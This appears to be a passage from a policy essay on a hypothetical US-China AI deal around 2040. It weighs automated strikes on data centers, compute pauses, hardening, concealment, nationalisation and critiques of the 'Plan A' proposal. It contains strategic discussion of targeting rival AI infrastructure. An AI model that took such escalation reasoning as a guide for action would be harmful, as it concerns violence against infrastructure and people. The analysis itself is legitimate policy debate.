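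China would have a further reason to hesitate. In 2040 it would hold about 20 percent of the world's compute and the United States about 35 percent. Both countries would also have chips in storage that the deal leaves alone. These would be split roughly as compute was before the deal, with about 80 percent belonging to the United States and 8 percent to China. If both sides lost everything except the stored chips, China would fall from more than half of America's compute to a tenth of it, even though it had kept its promise.

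One remedy that Forethought offers is to remove the human decision and program very reliable AI systems to bomb data centers when they detect a violation. That would take decision time close to zero, but nobody could then stop a false alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the report was wrong. If an automatic system had a 1 percent chance each year of a false alarm that led to an attack, the chance of at least one over ten years would be

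1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10 percent,

with most of two economies at stake.

Forethought leans toward the opposite approach, which is to halt the growth of compute first and let software improve slowly. A pause would then leave no huge stock of idle compute for a cheat to exploit. The drawbacks are that software leaks more easily than hardware, and that large models whose reasoning people can read are probably safer than small, efficient models whose reasoning they can't. Forethought says it does not know which approach is safer. Its best argument is that a government can add data centers later if restraint proves unnecessary, but will be very reluctant to destroy any it has already built.

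Other critics object to the politics. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, wrote that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, though both have their own interests and would bargain over sovereignty and security guarantees. He also denied that vulnerability necessarily leads to stability. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another online critique, called the plan half a deal because it details how each side could destroy the other's compute but gives no procedure for making decisions together. Without one, the two sides would have no obvious way to settle a dispute over whether an experiment broke the rules, except by threat.

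### How a rival would probably respond

A rival that saw preparations against its data centers would probably begin with the mildest responses, storing more copies of each model and spreading training over more sites. Neither provokes anyone, because companies do the same to guard against fires and power cuts.

Hardening takes longer. The United Arab Emirates began considering underground and blast-resistant buildings only after Iranian drones had hit data centers on its territory, so an attack can move a government to spend the money. A threat might do the same more slowly, as Iran's explanation for the plant at Fordow suggests. But a government that doubts its tunnels are deep enough, a fear Chinese state media have raised about buried nuclear sites, may prefer to spend on air defences and missiles.

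The largest data centers are hard to hide. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes data centers as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable. According to the Modern War Institute, a single training run could soon need up to a gigawatt of electricity, enough for a city. Power lines and waste heat on that scale show up in satellite images. A secret project would be easier to hide inside a data center that also serves ordinary customers. This is also dangerous, because a rival that discovered the deception would take it as evidence of a bid for dominance. The rival's preparations to strike would then have caused the behaviour that seems to justify an attack.

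A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected to Plan A on the grounds that researchers might publish an algorithm able to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make large sites unnecessary and AI development easy to hide. Another reader answered that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on scale. If the first reader is right, preparations to bomb data centers would focus on the wrong targets.

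A government might also take control of its AI companies. Nationalisation would let it combine their chips quickly after an attack and enforce secrecy. It would also make their data centers easier to classify as military objectives and look to other countries like the start of a national push for superintelligence. CNAS judged that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities but did not yet guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's. American preparations to stop a Chinese AGI might persuade Beijing that AGI matters more than it had thought, and so speed up the project they were meant to prevent.

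China would probably make plans to strike American data centers too. TechRadar asked whether China would be justified in bombing them for its own protection, and Chinese planners can ask the same question. The United States has far more compute and so more to lose. China would also have a head start if, as American agencies concluded, its hackers already have access to American power and water networks. Two countries with plans to strike each other's data centers would be in a tense position, but a somewhat safer one than Europe in 1914. Destroying a data center does not destroy the other side's missiles, so a country would gain less by striking first than an army in 1914 gained by mobilising a day earlier. That would change if either country came to depend on AI to run its defences.

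Preparation might also lead to talks, as the threat to North Korea's reactor may have done in 1994. The effect depends on who is ahead. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A argues that China should welcome an enforced tie because it is losing the race. China would therefore have a reason to negotiate even without an American threat. The United States has less reason to give up its lead, but a credible Chinese ability to sabotage American projects might give it one. If so, Chinese preparations would be the most likely to produce a deal, even though Washington would least like to see them.

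Observers would struggle to tell afterwards which of these responses the preparation had caused. China might bury a data center to save on cooling, merge its laboratories to save chips or join talks to get export controls lifted. An American official who had argued for a strike option could claim any of these as a success, and a critic could blame the option for driving data centers underground.
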